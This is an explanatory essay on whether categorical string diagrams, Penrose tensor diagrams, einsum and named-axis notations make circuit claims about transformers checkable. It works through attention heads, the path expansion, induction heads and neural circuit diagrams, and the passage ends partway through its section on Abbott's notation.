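# Whether diagrammatic and categorical formalisms make neural circuit claims verifiable

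## What a circuit claim is, and what it would mean to check one

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers choose the network's architecture, meaning which operations feed which others and how large the arrays passed between them are. Training then sets the weights, which are the numbers inside those operations. Researchers who want to know what the weights do usually end up making *circuit claims*, statements that certain parts of a particular trained network, connected in a specified way, compute a specified function.

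One well-known circuit claim concerns clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 on a twelve-hour dial is 2. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that was trained on such sums and learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which split a signal into waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect. The paper divides this kind of reverse engineering into three steps: the researcher breaks the network into parts, proposes what each part does, and tests the proposal. If the proposal fails, either the division or the description has to change. The first step is already hard because single neurons and other architectural units often respond to several unrelated things, so the units in a network's architecture diagram may not be the parts that matter.

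Category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things compose, comes in mainly at the testing step. Some researchers hold that circuit claims become checkable once people write networks as *string diagrams*, pictures of boxes and wires with fixed mathematical rules. Others hold that checking a claim takes experiments and numerical bounds, and that the notation is a matter of taste. Weighing the two views requires knowing something about the networks and deciding what "checking" means.

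### The parts of a transformer

Most circuit claims about language models concern transformers, the architecture those models use. The usual vocabulary for analyzing them comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Text enters the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues trained, a vector typically had 768 entries and a text had up to 2,048 tokens, so the model worked on an array of up to 2,048 by 768 numbers. Each layer computes something from this array and adds the result back to it. The running sum is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

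Layers come in two sorts, attention layers and MLP layers. An attention layer consists of several *attention heads*, which work in parallel and move information from one position to another. Each head has four matrices: query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, typically of 64 rows and 768 columns, and an output matrix $W_O$ of 768 rows and 64 columns. If $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, the head computes

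$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h(x)_i = W_O\, r_i .$$

The head compresses each position's vector, takes a weighted average of the compressed vectors, and expands the average back to full size. The weights $A_{ij}$ of that average form the attention pattern. The head computes them by taking the dot product of the query $W_Q x_i$ at the receiving position with the key $W_K x_j$ at each position up to and including that one, then applying the softmax function, which turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. So $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where a head draws information from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it passes on. For a fixed attention pattern, the head is a linear map, so doubling the input doubles the output, but the pattern itself depends nonlinearly on the input.

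An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, usually producing four times as many numbers as went in, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. The simplest such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis because they had made far less progress in understanding them. They also left out layer normalization, which rescales each vector before a layer uses it. Both operations are nonlinear, which makes it hard to reason about whole networks with linear algebra.

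Elhage and colleagues made a circuit claim about models with a single attention layer and no MLP. They claimed that each head adjusts the probabilities of skip-trigrams, their term for patterns of the form "A … B C". The head attends from the current token B to an earlier token A, and this changes the probability that C comes next. In an invented example, a head attends from "in" to an earlier "keep", which makes "mind" more likely.

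That claim has two layers, which are often confused. The first is that the scores of such a model are a sum of one term per head plus a term for the direct route from embedding to unembedding. Elhage and colleagues derive this by multiplying out the equation, so it holds for every model with that wiring, including one with random weights. The second is that a particular head links "keep" to "mind". Whether this is true depends on the numbers that training left in the head's matrices, so it can't be determined from the wiring alone.

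### Four kinds of check

People who write about verifying circuit claims mean at least four different things by it, and a claim can pass one check and fail another. A network small enough to do by hand shows the differences. It takes one number $x$, has two neurons and returns one number. Suppose training has produced

$$N(x) = 0.98\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 1.01\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

and a researcher claims that one neuron carries positive inputs, the other carries negative inputs, and together they return $x$ unchanged.

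A *well-formedness check* confirms that types and shapes fit together. The description passes because one number goes to two neurons, two numbers come out, and two output weights combine these into one. It would also pass with output weights of +1 and +1, but the network would then return the absolute value of $x$ and the claim would be badly wrong. The same problem arises in transformers, where the products $W_O W_V$ and $W_O W_K$ are both 768 × 768, so the check would miss the error if a researcher wrote the key matrix in place of the value matrix.

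An *equality proof* is a derivation that two descriptions denote the same function. If the output weights were exactly 1 and −1, the proof would take two lines: for positive $x$ the first term gives $x$ and the second gives zero, and for negative $x$ the first gives zero and the second gives $x$. With 0.98 and 1.01, the equation $N(x) = x$ is false, but equations that hold for any weights can still be proved. Elhage and colleagues rely on one of these when they treat heads as separate. The standard description of an attention layer stacks the results of all heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum of independent contributions.

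An *intervention test* changes an activation inside the network and compares the outcome with the explanation's prediction. For example, we can run the toy network on 0.5 but force the second neuron to 0.3, the value it would have on the input −0.3. If the claim is right, the output should be 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The network returns 0.49 − 0.303 = 0.187. Most people would call that a pass, but someone has to decide how close is close enough, and the result covers only the cases the researcher tried.

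A *proved bound* is a guarantee that holds for every input in a set. For every $x$ between −1 and 1, the output of the toy network differs from $x$ by at most 0.02, since the error is 2% of $x$ on the positive side and 1% on the negative. No finite series of experiments could establish that. But the bound supports only the part of the claim about the network's output. A network that multiplied its input by 0.99 would also satisfy the bound, even if none of its neurons separated positive from negative inputs. Supporting the part of the claim about neurons requires the intervention test or a second bound on the internal values.

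Well-formedness checks concern only the architecture, while intervention tests and proved bounds require the learned weights and so concern the trained network. An equality proof can concern either, depending on whether it treats the weights as variables or uses their learned values. Training seldom produces values that satisfy an exact equation, however. Since a circuit claim is about learned weights, a well-formedness check can refute a malformed claim but can never confirm a well-formed one. An equality proof about the architecture can be more useful, because it can turn a claim that nobody knows how to test into an equivalent, testable one.

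### Boxes, wires and the equations that pictures absorb

String diagrams are directly relevant to the first two of these checks. A *category* consists of types (objects, in the standard terminology) and processes between them (morphisms). If one process ends in the type where another begins, the two compose into a single process. Composition is associative, and every type has an identity process that does nothing. In a string diagram, types are wires and processes are boxes. Two processes are composed by connecting one box's output wire to the next box's input, and an identity process is a bare wire.

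Take a single type $N$ and two boxes, $f$ and $g$, each with one $N$-wire in and one out. In sequence they form $g \circ f$, meaning first $f$, then $g$. A *monoidal category* also lets processes stand side by side, written $f \otimes g$: two wires in, two wires out, with neither box touching the other. Sequence and juxtaposition have to fit together, and the equation that makes them fit is the *interchange law*. In general form it is

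$$(k \otimes h) \circ (g \otimes f) = (k \circ g) \otimes (h \circ f),$$

and for the two boxes here it reduces to the following picture.

```
──[ f ]────────        ────────[ f ]──
                   =
────────[ g ]──        ──[ g ]────────
```

$f$ acts before $g$ on the left and after it on the right, but the order makes no difference because they sit on different wires. Changing the order in symbols means remembering and applying an equation, while in the picture it means sliding a box along its wire.

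So far the boxes have no content. A *functor* supplies it by translating one category into another in a way that preserves composition, so that translating $g \circ f$ gives the same result as translating $g$ and $f$ separately and composing the translations. Functors between monoidal categories also preserve juxtaposition. Suppose a functor sends $N$ to the real numbers, $f$ to doubling and $g$ to ReLU. Then $g \circ f$ sends 3 to 6 and −3 to 0, while $f \otimes g$ sends the pair (3, −1) to (6, 0), by way of (6, −1) or (3, 0) depending on which box is applied first. Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023) explain in *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* that choosing a meaning for each kind of wire and each kind of box determines the meaning of every larger diagram. Category theorists call the bare wiring *syntax* and the functions assigned to it *semantics*. A transformer has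 the same diagram before and after training, but a different functor.

In 1991, André Joyal and Ross Street proved a coherence theorem that establishes how much diagrams alone can prove. *A survey of graphical languages for monoidal categories* (Selinger, 2009) presents it in this form: an equation between two well-formed terms follows from the axioms of monoidal categories if and only if their diagrams can be deformed into each other in the plane, without boxes or wires crossing and without any wire detaching from the border. If the category also allows wires to cross, as most applications require, the two diagrams need only contain the same boxes, connected in the same way.

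The theorem makes sliding boxes around a valid method of proof, and sometimes a much shorter one than symbolic proof. Street (2018), in *Calculating with string diagrams*, works through a diagram of four boxes $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Read in layers, it runs $c$ and $d$ together, then $b$, then $a$. A deformation changes the order to $c$, $a$, $d$, $b$ without changing the value. Delpeuch and Vicary (2022), in *Normalization for Planar String Diagrams and a Quadratic Equivalence Algorithm*, consider two boxes with no wires. The symbolic proof that their order does not matter takes ten steps, several of which insert identities for no obvious reason, while the diagrammatic proof just rotates the boxes around each other in the plane. They also close a gap in the theorem, whose original proof covered only deformations that keep every wire running forwards. Finally, they show that a computer can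 decide this kind of equality quickly, in time proportional to the number of boxes and wires for connected diagrams.

The theorem covers equality *by the axioms*, which means equality under every possible choice of functor. On a single wire, the diagrams $g \circ f$ and $f \circ g$ do not deform into each other. They are still equal under the functor above, because doubling a number and then applying ReLU gives the same answer as applying ReLU and then doubling. If $f$ means "add one" instead, they are no longer equal, since $g \circ f$ sends −3 to 0 and $f \circ g$ sends it to 1. The first equality is therefore a fact about doubling and ReLU, and anyone who wants to use it in a diagram has to prove it by other means and add it to the rules. Piedeleu and Zanasi explain that such an extra equation allows one piece of a diagram to be replaced by another wherever it occurs. Nearly all the interesting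 facts about a trained network are of this kind, and a fast algorithm for deformations does not help find them.

### Tensor products and Cartesian products

When wires carry vectors, placing them "side by side" can mean either of two operations. The *Cartesian product* pairs a vector of $m$ entries with one of $n$ entries, giving a list of $m + n$ numbers. For vector spaces, it coincides with the direct sum. The *tensor product* instead has elements with $m \times n$ entries, one for each pairing of an entry from the first vector with an entry from the second. Selinger lists vector spaces as a monoidal category under either operation, and the choice determines what a diagram can express.

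Tensor products suit linear algebra on arrays. The 2,048 by 768 array in a transformer becomes two wires, one for the position and one for the entries of the vector, and a matrix that acts along one axis becomes a box on one wire. The attention head then shows the interchange law at work. $W_V$ and $W_O$ act on the vector wire and the attention pattern $A$ acts on the position wire, so Elhage and colleagues can write the head as three steps and merge them:

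$$(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_O)\,(A \otimes \mathrm{Id})\,(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_V) = A \otimes W_O W_V .$$

For a fixed $A$, this holds for any weights. It expresses in one formula that where a head draws information from is separate from what information it moves.

When vectors are combined by tensor product, no linear map copies every vector, so a diagram whose boxes are linear maps cannot contain a box that does. For example, two copies of $v = (1, 2)$ give $v \otimes v = (1, 2, 2, 4)$, the four products of an entry with an entry. Two copies of the doubled vector $(2, 4)$ give $(4, 8, 8, 16)$, which is four times the earlier result, but a linear map would have to give twice that result. One linear map does copy the basis vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ correctly, and tensor diagrams use it often, but it sends $(1, 2)$ to $(1, 0, 0, 2)$ instead of $(1, 2, 2, 4)$.

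Every transformer layer copies the residual stream, using one copy as input and leaving the other in place for the sum. The toy network above also copies $x$ by sending it to two neurons. Cartesian products allow this without difficulty. The copy of $(1, 2)$ is the list $(1, 2, 1, 2)$, and doubling the vector doubles the list. A Cartesian diagram may also delete an unused wire, and its boxes may be any functions, including ReLU and softmax. But it loses the array's axes. The array becomes either one thick wire or 2,048 parallel ones, so only a written label can distinguish an operation along positions from one along vector entries.

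Unrestricted copying has a second drawback. In a Cartesian category, applying a function and copying the result equals copying the input and applying the function to each copy. The two diagrams denote the same thing but have different numbers of boxes, so, as Piedeleu and Zanasi point out, comparing their connections is no longer enough to decide whether two diagrams are equal. Tensor diagrams for finite-dimensional spaces let a wire bend back, so that an input becomes an output. Piedeleu and Zanasi also show that if a single product has both bendable wires and universal copying, any two processes with the same input and output types are equal. A formal language for transformers therefore has to combine two kinds of juxtaposition or give up one of these features.

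Probabilistic models need another kind of category, because tossing one coin and writing the result down twice differs from tossing two coins. In a *Markov category*, diagrams can copy values and discard processes, but they cannot freely duplicate a random process.

### Who holds what

The fullest statement of the categorical view is *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026). It argues that researchers rarely specify what interpreting a network should achieve, so it is unclear what would make an explanation valid. To address this, it first defines a *compositional model*, which consists of a string diagram for the wiring, a monoidal category of meanings, and a functor that connects them. Explanations then become mathematical objects on which one can impose conditions, such as requiring two routes through a diagram to agree. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in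 Terms of Symmetries* (2026) also treats string diagrams as "fully formal objects" and uses them in Markov categories. But there the diagrams supply only candidate models, and whether a model counts as interpretable depends on further symmetry conditions that refer to a particular user.

A more modest programme aims only to describe architectures. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (Crescenzi, 2024) surveys diagrams that describe a network in enough detail for a programmer to implement it, and leaves out categorical work on explanation. Success in this programme would be valuable, but it would not make circuit claims any less uncertain.

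On the experimental side, Sharkey and colleagues treat a description of a component as a hypothesis and validation as a test of it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report calls within the field for falsifiable and reproducible claims, and propose a common framework for evaluating them. Neither position requires a diagram. Elhage and colleagues founded the experimental tradition, but they are closer to the middle than that might suggest. They chose their tensor notation because it brought out structure that the usual equations hide, and then examined trained models to see what the heads did.

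Both sides accept that shapes must match and that the algebra is valid, but they disagree about how much this establishes about a trained network. The categorical side expects the formalism to let checks on separate parts combine into a check on the whole, and to yield equations that extend through the nonlinear layers. It also expects people to reason better with pictures than with indices. The experimentalists reply that a functor assigns a function to each box, but somebody still has to find out whether the network computes that function.

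## The case for tensor diagrams as a clearer notation for circuits

The most modest claim for tensor diagrams is that they help people see what a circuit does and explain it to others. This would make them worth using even if they proved nothing about trained networks. Clearer notation would help with transformers because their arrays have many axes: one for positions, one for vector entries, and often one for heads and another for the texts in a batch. Matrix notation has only rows and columns, and readers have to remember what these stand for.

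Elhage and colleagues wrote attention heads as tensor products for clarity, arguing that the easiest form of a computation to understand is probably not the fastest to run. For example, multiplying $W_O$ and $W_V$ into one 768 × 768 matrix would be an inefficient way to run a model, but the product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is natural to study because it determines everything a head does with the information it moves. Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, redrew much of their analysis in a notation that Roger Penrose introduced in 1971 and that quantum physicists use for large sums over indices. Taylor finds the drawings easier to parse at a glance than formulas but allows that this may be a personal preference, a question that only studies of readers could settle.

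### Reading a tensor diagram

Here, a tensor is an array of numbers. In a diagram it is a shape with one leg per axis, so a vector has one leg, a matrix has two and a single number has none. Joining two legs means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. For example, joining the legs of the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 4) gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, which is a single number because no leg is left free. Two unjoined shapes side by side represent a tensor product.

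Some identities are then easy to see. Joining a matrix's two legs gives its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The drawing for the trace of $AB$ is a loop with two boxes, and sliding one box around the loop gives the drawing for the trace of $BA$, so the two traces are equal. Taylor also gives a larger example, a product of ten tensors summed over thirteen indices. In symbols, a reader has to match the indices pair by pair to find out what kind of object the result is. The drawing is a ladder with no free legs, so the result is a number.

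Taylor draws the whole of GPT-2 this way, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. If we hold the attention pattern fixed, a single head looks like this:

```
      ┌──[   A   ]──────────────  position
  x ──┤
      └──[ W_V ]───[ W_O ]──────  vector entry
```

The position wire passes only through $A$. The same is true throughout the drawing of GPT-2, so only attention patterns can move information between tokens. The MLPs sit on the other wire and treat each token separately. The formula $A \otimes W_O W_V$ expresses this for one head, but a reader can check it for the entire network by following one line in the drawing. Taylor also replaces the wire that indexes the heads with a sum of separate diagrams, which shows that heads in the same layer work independently. These facts are about the architecture, so they hold for any weights.

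Physicists developed tensor diagrams for purely multilinear calculations, so softmax, layer normalization and the nonlinear functions in MLPs do not fit. Taylor handles them by enclosing part of the diagram in a "bubble". The reader has to compute everything inside the bubble before applying the nonlinear function, whereas ordinary joins can be computed in any order. Tensor diagrams also have no box for copying the residual stream, but Taylor points out that copying is not a problem if the network later adds the copies instead of multiplying them, as it does when the attention pattern is fixed.

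### The path expansion of a two-layer transformer

The main derivation that Taylor redraws is the *path expansion*, which Elhage and colleagues use to split a network into separate routes from input to output. Take a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLPs or layer normalization. Superscripts 1 and 2 label the layers and are not powers. Each layer adds its head's output to the residual stream, so it acts on the stream as $\mathrm{Id} + A \otimes W_{OV}$. With $W_E$ for the embedding and $W_U$ for the unembedding, the whole network is

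$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\,(\mathrm{Id} + A^2 \otimes W_{OV}^2)\,(\mathrm{Id} + A^1 \otimes W_{OV}^1)\,(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E).$$

Multiplying out the brackets and applying the interchange law to each product gives

$$\begin{aligned} T = {} & \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; A^1 \otimes W_U W_{OV}^1 W_E \;+\; A^2 \otimes W_U W_{OV}^2 W_E \\ & + A^2 A^1 \otimes W_U W_{OV}^2 W_{OV}^1 W_E . \end{aligned}$$

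The term with $\mathrm{Id}$ is the direct path, which skips both heads and can only predict the next token from the current one. The terms with a single $A$ go through one head each. Elhage and colleagues call the term with $A^2 A^1$ a *virtual attention head* because, like a real head, it has its own attention pattern and matrix. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends to the token two places back.

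This formula treats $A^2$ as given, but the second head computes its pattern from a stream that the first head has already changed. Let $x_i$ be the embedded token at position $i$ and $u_i$ the vector that the first head adds there. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ for the second head, its score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$, before the softmax, is

$$(x_i + u_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(x_j + u_j) = x_i^\top W_{QK} x_j + u_i^\top W_{QK} x_j + x_i^\top W_{QK} u_j + u_i^\top W_{QK} u_j .$$

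The part with $u_i$ alone is *Q-composition*, in which the first head's output affects the second head's query. The part with $u_j$ alone is *K-composition*, in which that output affects the keys the query is matched against. *V-composition* is the virtual head from the previous formula, in which the second head moves the first head's output.

With diagrams, one step covers both calculations. Taylor splits the stream after the first layer into $x$ and $u$ and draws each separately. The second layer uses the stream three times, for queries, keys and values, each of which can use $x$ or $u$, giving eight diagrams. Two more, for $x$ and $u$, bypass the second layer. Three of the ten diagrams, the direct path and one path through each head alone, involve no composition. Another three have a single Q-, K- or V-composition, and the remaining four combine two or three compositions. The drawings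 also show why V-composition is the simplest kind. Its two attention patterns lie on the same wire and multiply into one matrix, whereas Q- and K-composition put the first head's output inside the second head's softmax bubble.

The expansion also stops being exact at that bubble. The four-term formula for $T$ and the formula for the scores hold for any attention patterns. The ten-term sum, however, splits the scores and applies softmax to each piece separately. Taylor says that the expansion is "not technically true as written" for this reason. For example, suppose a head can attend to two positions, and two parts of the score each contribute $(\ln 3, 0)$. Softmax turns either part alone into weights of 0.75 and 0.25, but it turns their sum into 0.9 and 0.1. Adding the two separate patterns gives 1.5 and 0.5, which is not an attention pattern.

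Taylor nevertheless considers these nonlinearities "pretty linear", since they only mask, rescale and make each row add up to one. That seems to understate how nonlinear softmax is, because it exponentiates the scores before normalizing them. Layer normalization is easier to handle. Elhage and colleagues show that neighbouring weights can absorb most of it, leaving only a division by one number per position. This division rescales every path through a given layer by the same factor, so paths are easy to compare only if they go through the same layers.

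The number of terms is also a problem. With 12 heads per layer, each layer has 13 routes, one through each head and one past them all. Two layers give 169 paths and twelve layers give about 23 trillion, even with fixed attention patterns and no MLPs. A network designed to be multilinear would avoid the softmax problem, but its number of paths would grow just as fast. Taylor concludes that the expansion is useful only if a few short paths account for most of the network's output, and that researchers have to check this empirically.

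Elhage and colleagues did check it for V-composition in a trained two-layer model. They first ran the model and recorded its attention patterns. In a second run, they fixed the attention to those patterns and replaced all head outputs with zeros, leaving only the direct path. They also saved what each head would have written. In a third run, they inserted the saved outputs, which restored the paths through one head. Further runs restored longer paths in the same way. The expansion includes virtual heads as terms, but it took this experiment to measure their effect. The differences in prediction error between the runs showed that virtual heads contributed little in this model.

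### An induction head by hand

The best-known circuit in this framework is the *induction head*, which continues repeated text. If "brown fox" appeared earlier and "brown" appears again, the head raises the probability of "fox". Taylor builds an induction head from K-composition, and the shortest text that shows how it works is A B A.

Let the vector for A be $(1, 0)$ and the vector for B be $(0, 1)$. The first head attends to the previous position and copies the token there, so $u_k = x_{k-1}$. Position 2 receives A and position 3 receives B. Nothing precedes position 1, so let $u_1 = 0$. (A real head has to attend to something, and the models that Elhage and colleagues trained use a special token at the start of the text as a default.) The second head compares tokens directly, so its $W_{QK}$ is the identity. The K-composition part of its score from position $q$ to position $k$ is then

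$$x_q \cdot u_k = x_q \cdot x_{k-1}.$$

For the last A, at $q = 3$, the score is 0 at position 1, 1 at position 2 because A came before it, and 0 at position 3 because B came before it. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights of about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, so the last A attends mainly to B, and the head copies B into the prediction. If the network's weights make the scores ten times larger, nearly all the attention goes to B.

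In a tensor diagram this score is a single chain, with $W_{OV}$ from the first head and $W_{QK}$ from the second:

```
 q ──[ x ]──[ W_QK ]──[ W_OV ]──[ x ]──[ A¹ ]── k
```

In the example, $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are identities, so they become bare wires. The rest of the circuit compares each token with every other token's predecessor, which is easier to see in the diagram than in the general formula.

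But the chain is only one of the four parts of the score. If the second head compares the full residual streams, $x + u$ with $x + u$, the last A gets these scores:

| Part of the score | Position 1 (A) | Position 2 (B) | Position 3 (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No composition | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q-composition | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| K-composition | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q- and K-composition together | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 2 |

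Now B ties with the last A itself, and the circuit fails. To avoid this, the first head could write its copy into separate entries of the vector, and the second head could take its queries from the original entries and its keys from the new ones. Taylor notes that the learned matrices have to suppress the unwanted terms in some way like this. The wiring is identical in both cases, so a diagram of the architecture cannot show whether the matrices suppress those terms.

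The example shows that two attention layers with simple weights can continue repeated text. Taylor also computed the hand-built circuit's attention pattern on six random vectors repeated three times, and it resembled that of a real induction head. This confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show what any trained network does, because no training was involved.

To test whether a model uses the A B A mechanism, Elhage and colleagues had to examine a trained two-layer model. They gave it a sequence of random tokens that repeated three times, so ordinary word statistics could not help. Several second-layer heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous copy of the current one. In these heads, the matrices that should match and copy tokens according to the theory had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues, as expected, although the researchers warn that positive eigenvalues do not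 prove copying in every sense. Together, these results are good evidence that the model used something like the A B A mechanism.

One of their measurements went wrong in an instructive way. To find out which heads compose, they multiplied the matrices involved and took the Frobenius norm of the product, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Their software reordered the matrices to save time. Reordering $AB$ as $BA$ preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues, but it does not preserve this norm. For example,

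$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

give $AB = 0$ but $BA = A$, whose norm is 1. In a tensor diagram, the squared norm is a loop that contains each matrix twice, once reversed, and no amount of sliding turns the loop for $AB$ into the loop for $BA$. Someone who had drawn it might have caught the error. That is a real point in favour of diagrams, though the bug was in a software library, where programmers seldom draw anything. The corrected figure still showed strong K-composition with the previous-token head. It also showed that two of the induction heads relied on another head, which attends to the last several tokens. So the trained circuit was more complicated than the textbook one, and researchers learned this from the weights.

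### Einsum strings and named axes

Most of the other alternatives to ad hoc notation are text. The most widely used is *einsum*, short for Einstein summation, which programming libraries provide as a function. It takes a string with one letter per axis. In `ij,jk->ik`, `j` is missing from the output, so the function sums over it, which gives a matrix product. The string contains the same information as a tensor diagram without bubbles, with letters in place of legs.

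For a long time, einsum lacked a precise definition. Yang and Shan (2026), in *Formalizing einsum with Named Tensor Notation*, point out that PyTorch accepts `ii->i` to extract a matrix's diagonal, while another library gives an error. They define a small language of sums, products and repetition along new axes, and prove rules for rewriting its expressions in Lean, a program that checks proofs. One general rule covers swapping repetition with summation. For example, repeating the vector (3, 2) along a new axis of length 2 and then summing over that axis gives (6, 4), so dropping the repetition requires multiplying by 2. A machine can therefore check proofs that tensor calculations are equal without using diagrams. These proofs do not extend to softmax or ReLU, which the language leaves out.

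Chiang, Rush and Barak (2021), in *Named Tensor Notation*, wanted a notation for papers, and they start from the standard formula for attention:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The formula does not specify whether the rows of $Q$ and $K$ are tokens or features, or along which axis the softmax runs. The second ambiguity matters as much as the first. For the scores

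$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \ln 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

softmax along the rows gives (0.25, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.5), while softmax along the columns gives a matrix with rows (0.5, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.25). Both have the same shape, so a program with the wrong choice may run without complaint.

They solve this by giving each axis a name, such as `seq` for positions, `key` for the features of queries and keys, and `val` for the features of values. The order of the axes no longer matters, and each operation specifies by name the axis it works on. An operation defined on small tensors also extends automatically to larger ones, which programmers call *broadcasting*. For example, attention defined for a single query works as written for many queries, heads and texts, because it repeats along any axis not named in its definition.

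Names also make the well-formedness check stronger. A check of sizes alone misses a key matrix written in place of a value matrix. Named axes reveal the mistake because $W_O$ takes a `val` axis as input, while $W_K$ outputs a `key` axis. Labelled wires in a diagram would reveal it equally well. Neither notation would reveal whether training had put the wrong numbers into $W_V$.

Chiang and colleagues considered graphical notation but rejected it. They grant that it is obviously useful for visualization and could leave axes unordered. But they think it suits linear functions best, takes more effort to draw, and corresponds less clearly to code in most programming languages. The objection about linear functions is the strongest. Named notation uses the same style for a softmax along `seq` as for a sum along `seq`, whereas Taylor has to add bubbles to a system not designed for them, and each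 bubble still needs a label for its axis.

However, a precise way to write softmax does not provide a way to calculate with it. The law that Chiang and colleagues use to regroup products applies to multiplications and sums. It cannot be used to split a softmax into one term per path, and the same obstacle exists in any notation.

Fervers, Bullinger and colleagues (2026) object in *It's All Just Vectorization* that named tensors, one of the textual remedies, force programmers to rename axes and do not work smoothly with existing Python libraries. Even self-attention needs a renaming, because the same sequence supplies both the queries and the keys. Einsum covers only multiplication and summation. Their alternative, einx, keeps the strings but puts brackets around the axes an operation works on, and the operation is repeated over the unbracketed axes. Softmax, indexing and matrix products then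 all follow one set of rules. A string of this kind may well be better than a drawing for stating exactly what a layer computes. Drawings are still better when a calculation involves many tensors and the reader needs to see how they connect.

### Diagrams for models built to be interpretable

Elhage et al. and Taylor use their notation to analyze networks that were not designed to be interpretable. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, applies Penrose diagrams to models that are interpretable by construction. He answers the complaint about code by pairing the diagrams with einsum calls. Each wire becomes an index letter in the call, so a programmer can translate a diagram into working PyTorch almost mechanically.

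For such models, part of the interpretation follows from the wiring. A *neural additive model*, for example, sends each input feature through its own small network and adds up the results. The features never mix before the final sum, whatever the weights. A reader can see this at once in the diagram but has to trace the indices to see it in the usual formula.

Other parts of the interpretation do not follow from the diagram. A *concept bottleneck* is a layer whose outputs designers train to match human labels, such as whether an object is round. A *sparse autoencoder* turns a network's activations into a long list of mostly zero numbers, which researchers then try to interpret. Barbiero observes that both compute their concepts with the same tensor operation, a matrix product followed by a nonlinear function. They differ in their training and in what the resulting numbers mean. Their diagrams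 are therefore the same, and checking whether the unit labelled "round" responds to round things requires examining the trained model.

Barbiero's main example is Steerling-8B, the largest publicly available language model of this kind at the time. Its essential operations, written for one attention head and no batch axis, fit into about 30 lines of code and a one-page diagram, which shows at a glance that it is a residual model. The code computes a combined concept vector for each token, subtracts it from the token's vector to isolate what the concepts leave out, and then adds it back before the final prediction. As printed, these two steps cancel, so switching a concept on or off would leave the prediction unchanged, even though such a model is meant to let concepts shape the output. The listing is a simplification, and the actual model may do something else between the two steps. Checking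 the shapes or comparing the code with the diagram would not reveal the cancellation, because every shape fits and every line has its counterpart. A reader can find it by doing the algebra or by changing a concept and watching the output.

Barbiero acknowledges that tensor diagrams are exact only for multilinear operations. Nonlinear functions, masks and steps such as keeping only the largest few values need ad hoc additions, and a full diagram of a large model becomes unwieldy. Barbiero therefore suggests using small tensor diagrams for individual components and a coarser graph for the overall structure. Designers who want nonlinear operations and broadcasting in the notation itself need a richer language, such as Vincent Abbott's neural circuit diagrams.

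## The case for a formal language of network architectures

A network's architecture is an exactly defined mathematical function, but researchers usually describe it with a mix of equations, informal figures and code. Vincent Abbott, Gioele Zardini and others want to replace this mix with a single formal object that people can draw and computers can manipulate. In *Neural Circuit Diagrams*, Abbott (2024) argues for this by examining *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Like Chiang and colleagues, he objects that its equations do not specify which axes softmax and matrix multiplication act on. The figures also omit the axes, and they leave unclear where the queries, keys and values come from. One figure shows these as three separate inputs to a head. The figure of the whole model shows them as copies of a single array in one place, but in another it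 shows the queries coming from a different array than the keys and values.

In a translation model, attention can take its queries from the sentence the model is writing and its keys and values from the sentence it is translating, and the two sentences may have different lengths. A reader who doesn't know this misses much of what attention can do. Abbott points out that adding labels would not fix the figures, because they leave out the necessary facts. The code contains those facts, but it ties the reader to one programming framework, and without a separate blueprint there is nothing to check the code against.

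### Axes and tuples in one picture

Transformers are hard to draw formally because they need both the axes that tensor products keep and the free copying that Cartesian products allow. Neural circuit diagrams use both products and mark the difference with a dashed line. Wires stacked directly on top of each other are the axes of one array, and a dashed line separates one array from the next:

```
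  q ─────────
  d ─────────
  - - - - - -
  x ─────────
  d ─────────
```

This is a pair of arrays, one with q × d entries for the queries and one with x × d entries for the keys. If q is 3, x is 5 and d is 2, the pair contains 6 + 10 = 16 numbers. Without the dashed line, the four wires would stand for a single array of 3 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 60 numbers.

An axis can also run past a box, which means that the operation in the box is repeated along that axis. Softmax on an array of n rows and x columns therefore has two different drawings:

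```
  n ───────────────── n        n ───[ softmax ]─── n
  x ───[ softmax ]─── x        x ───────────────── x
```

On the left, softmax runs along each row. On the right, it runs down each column.

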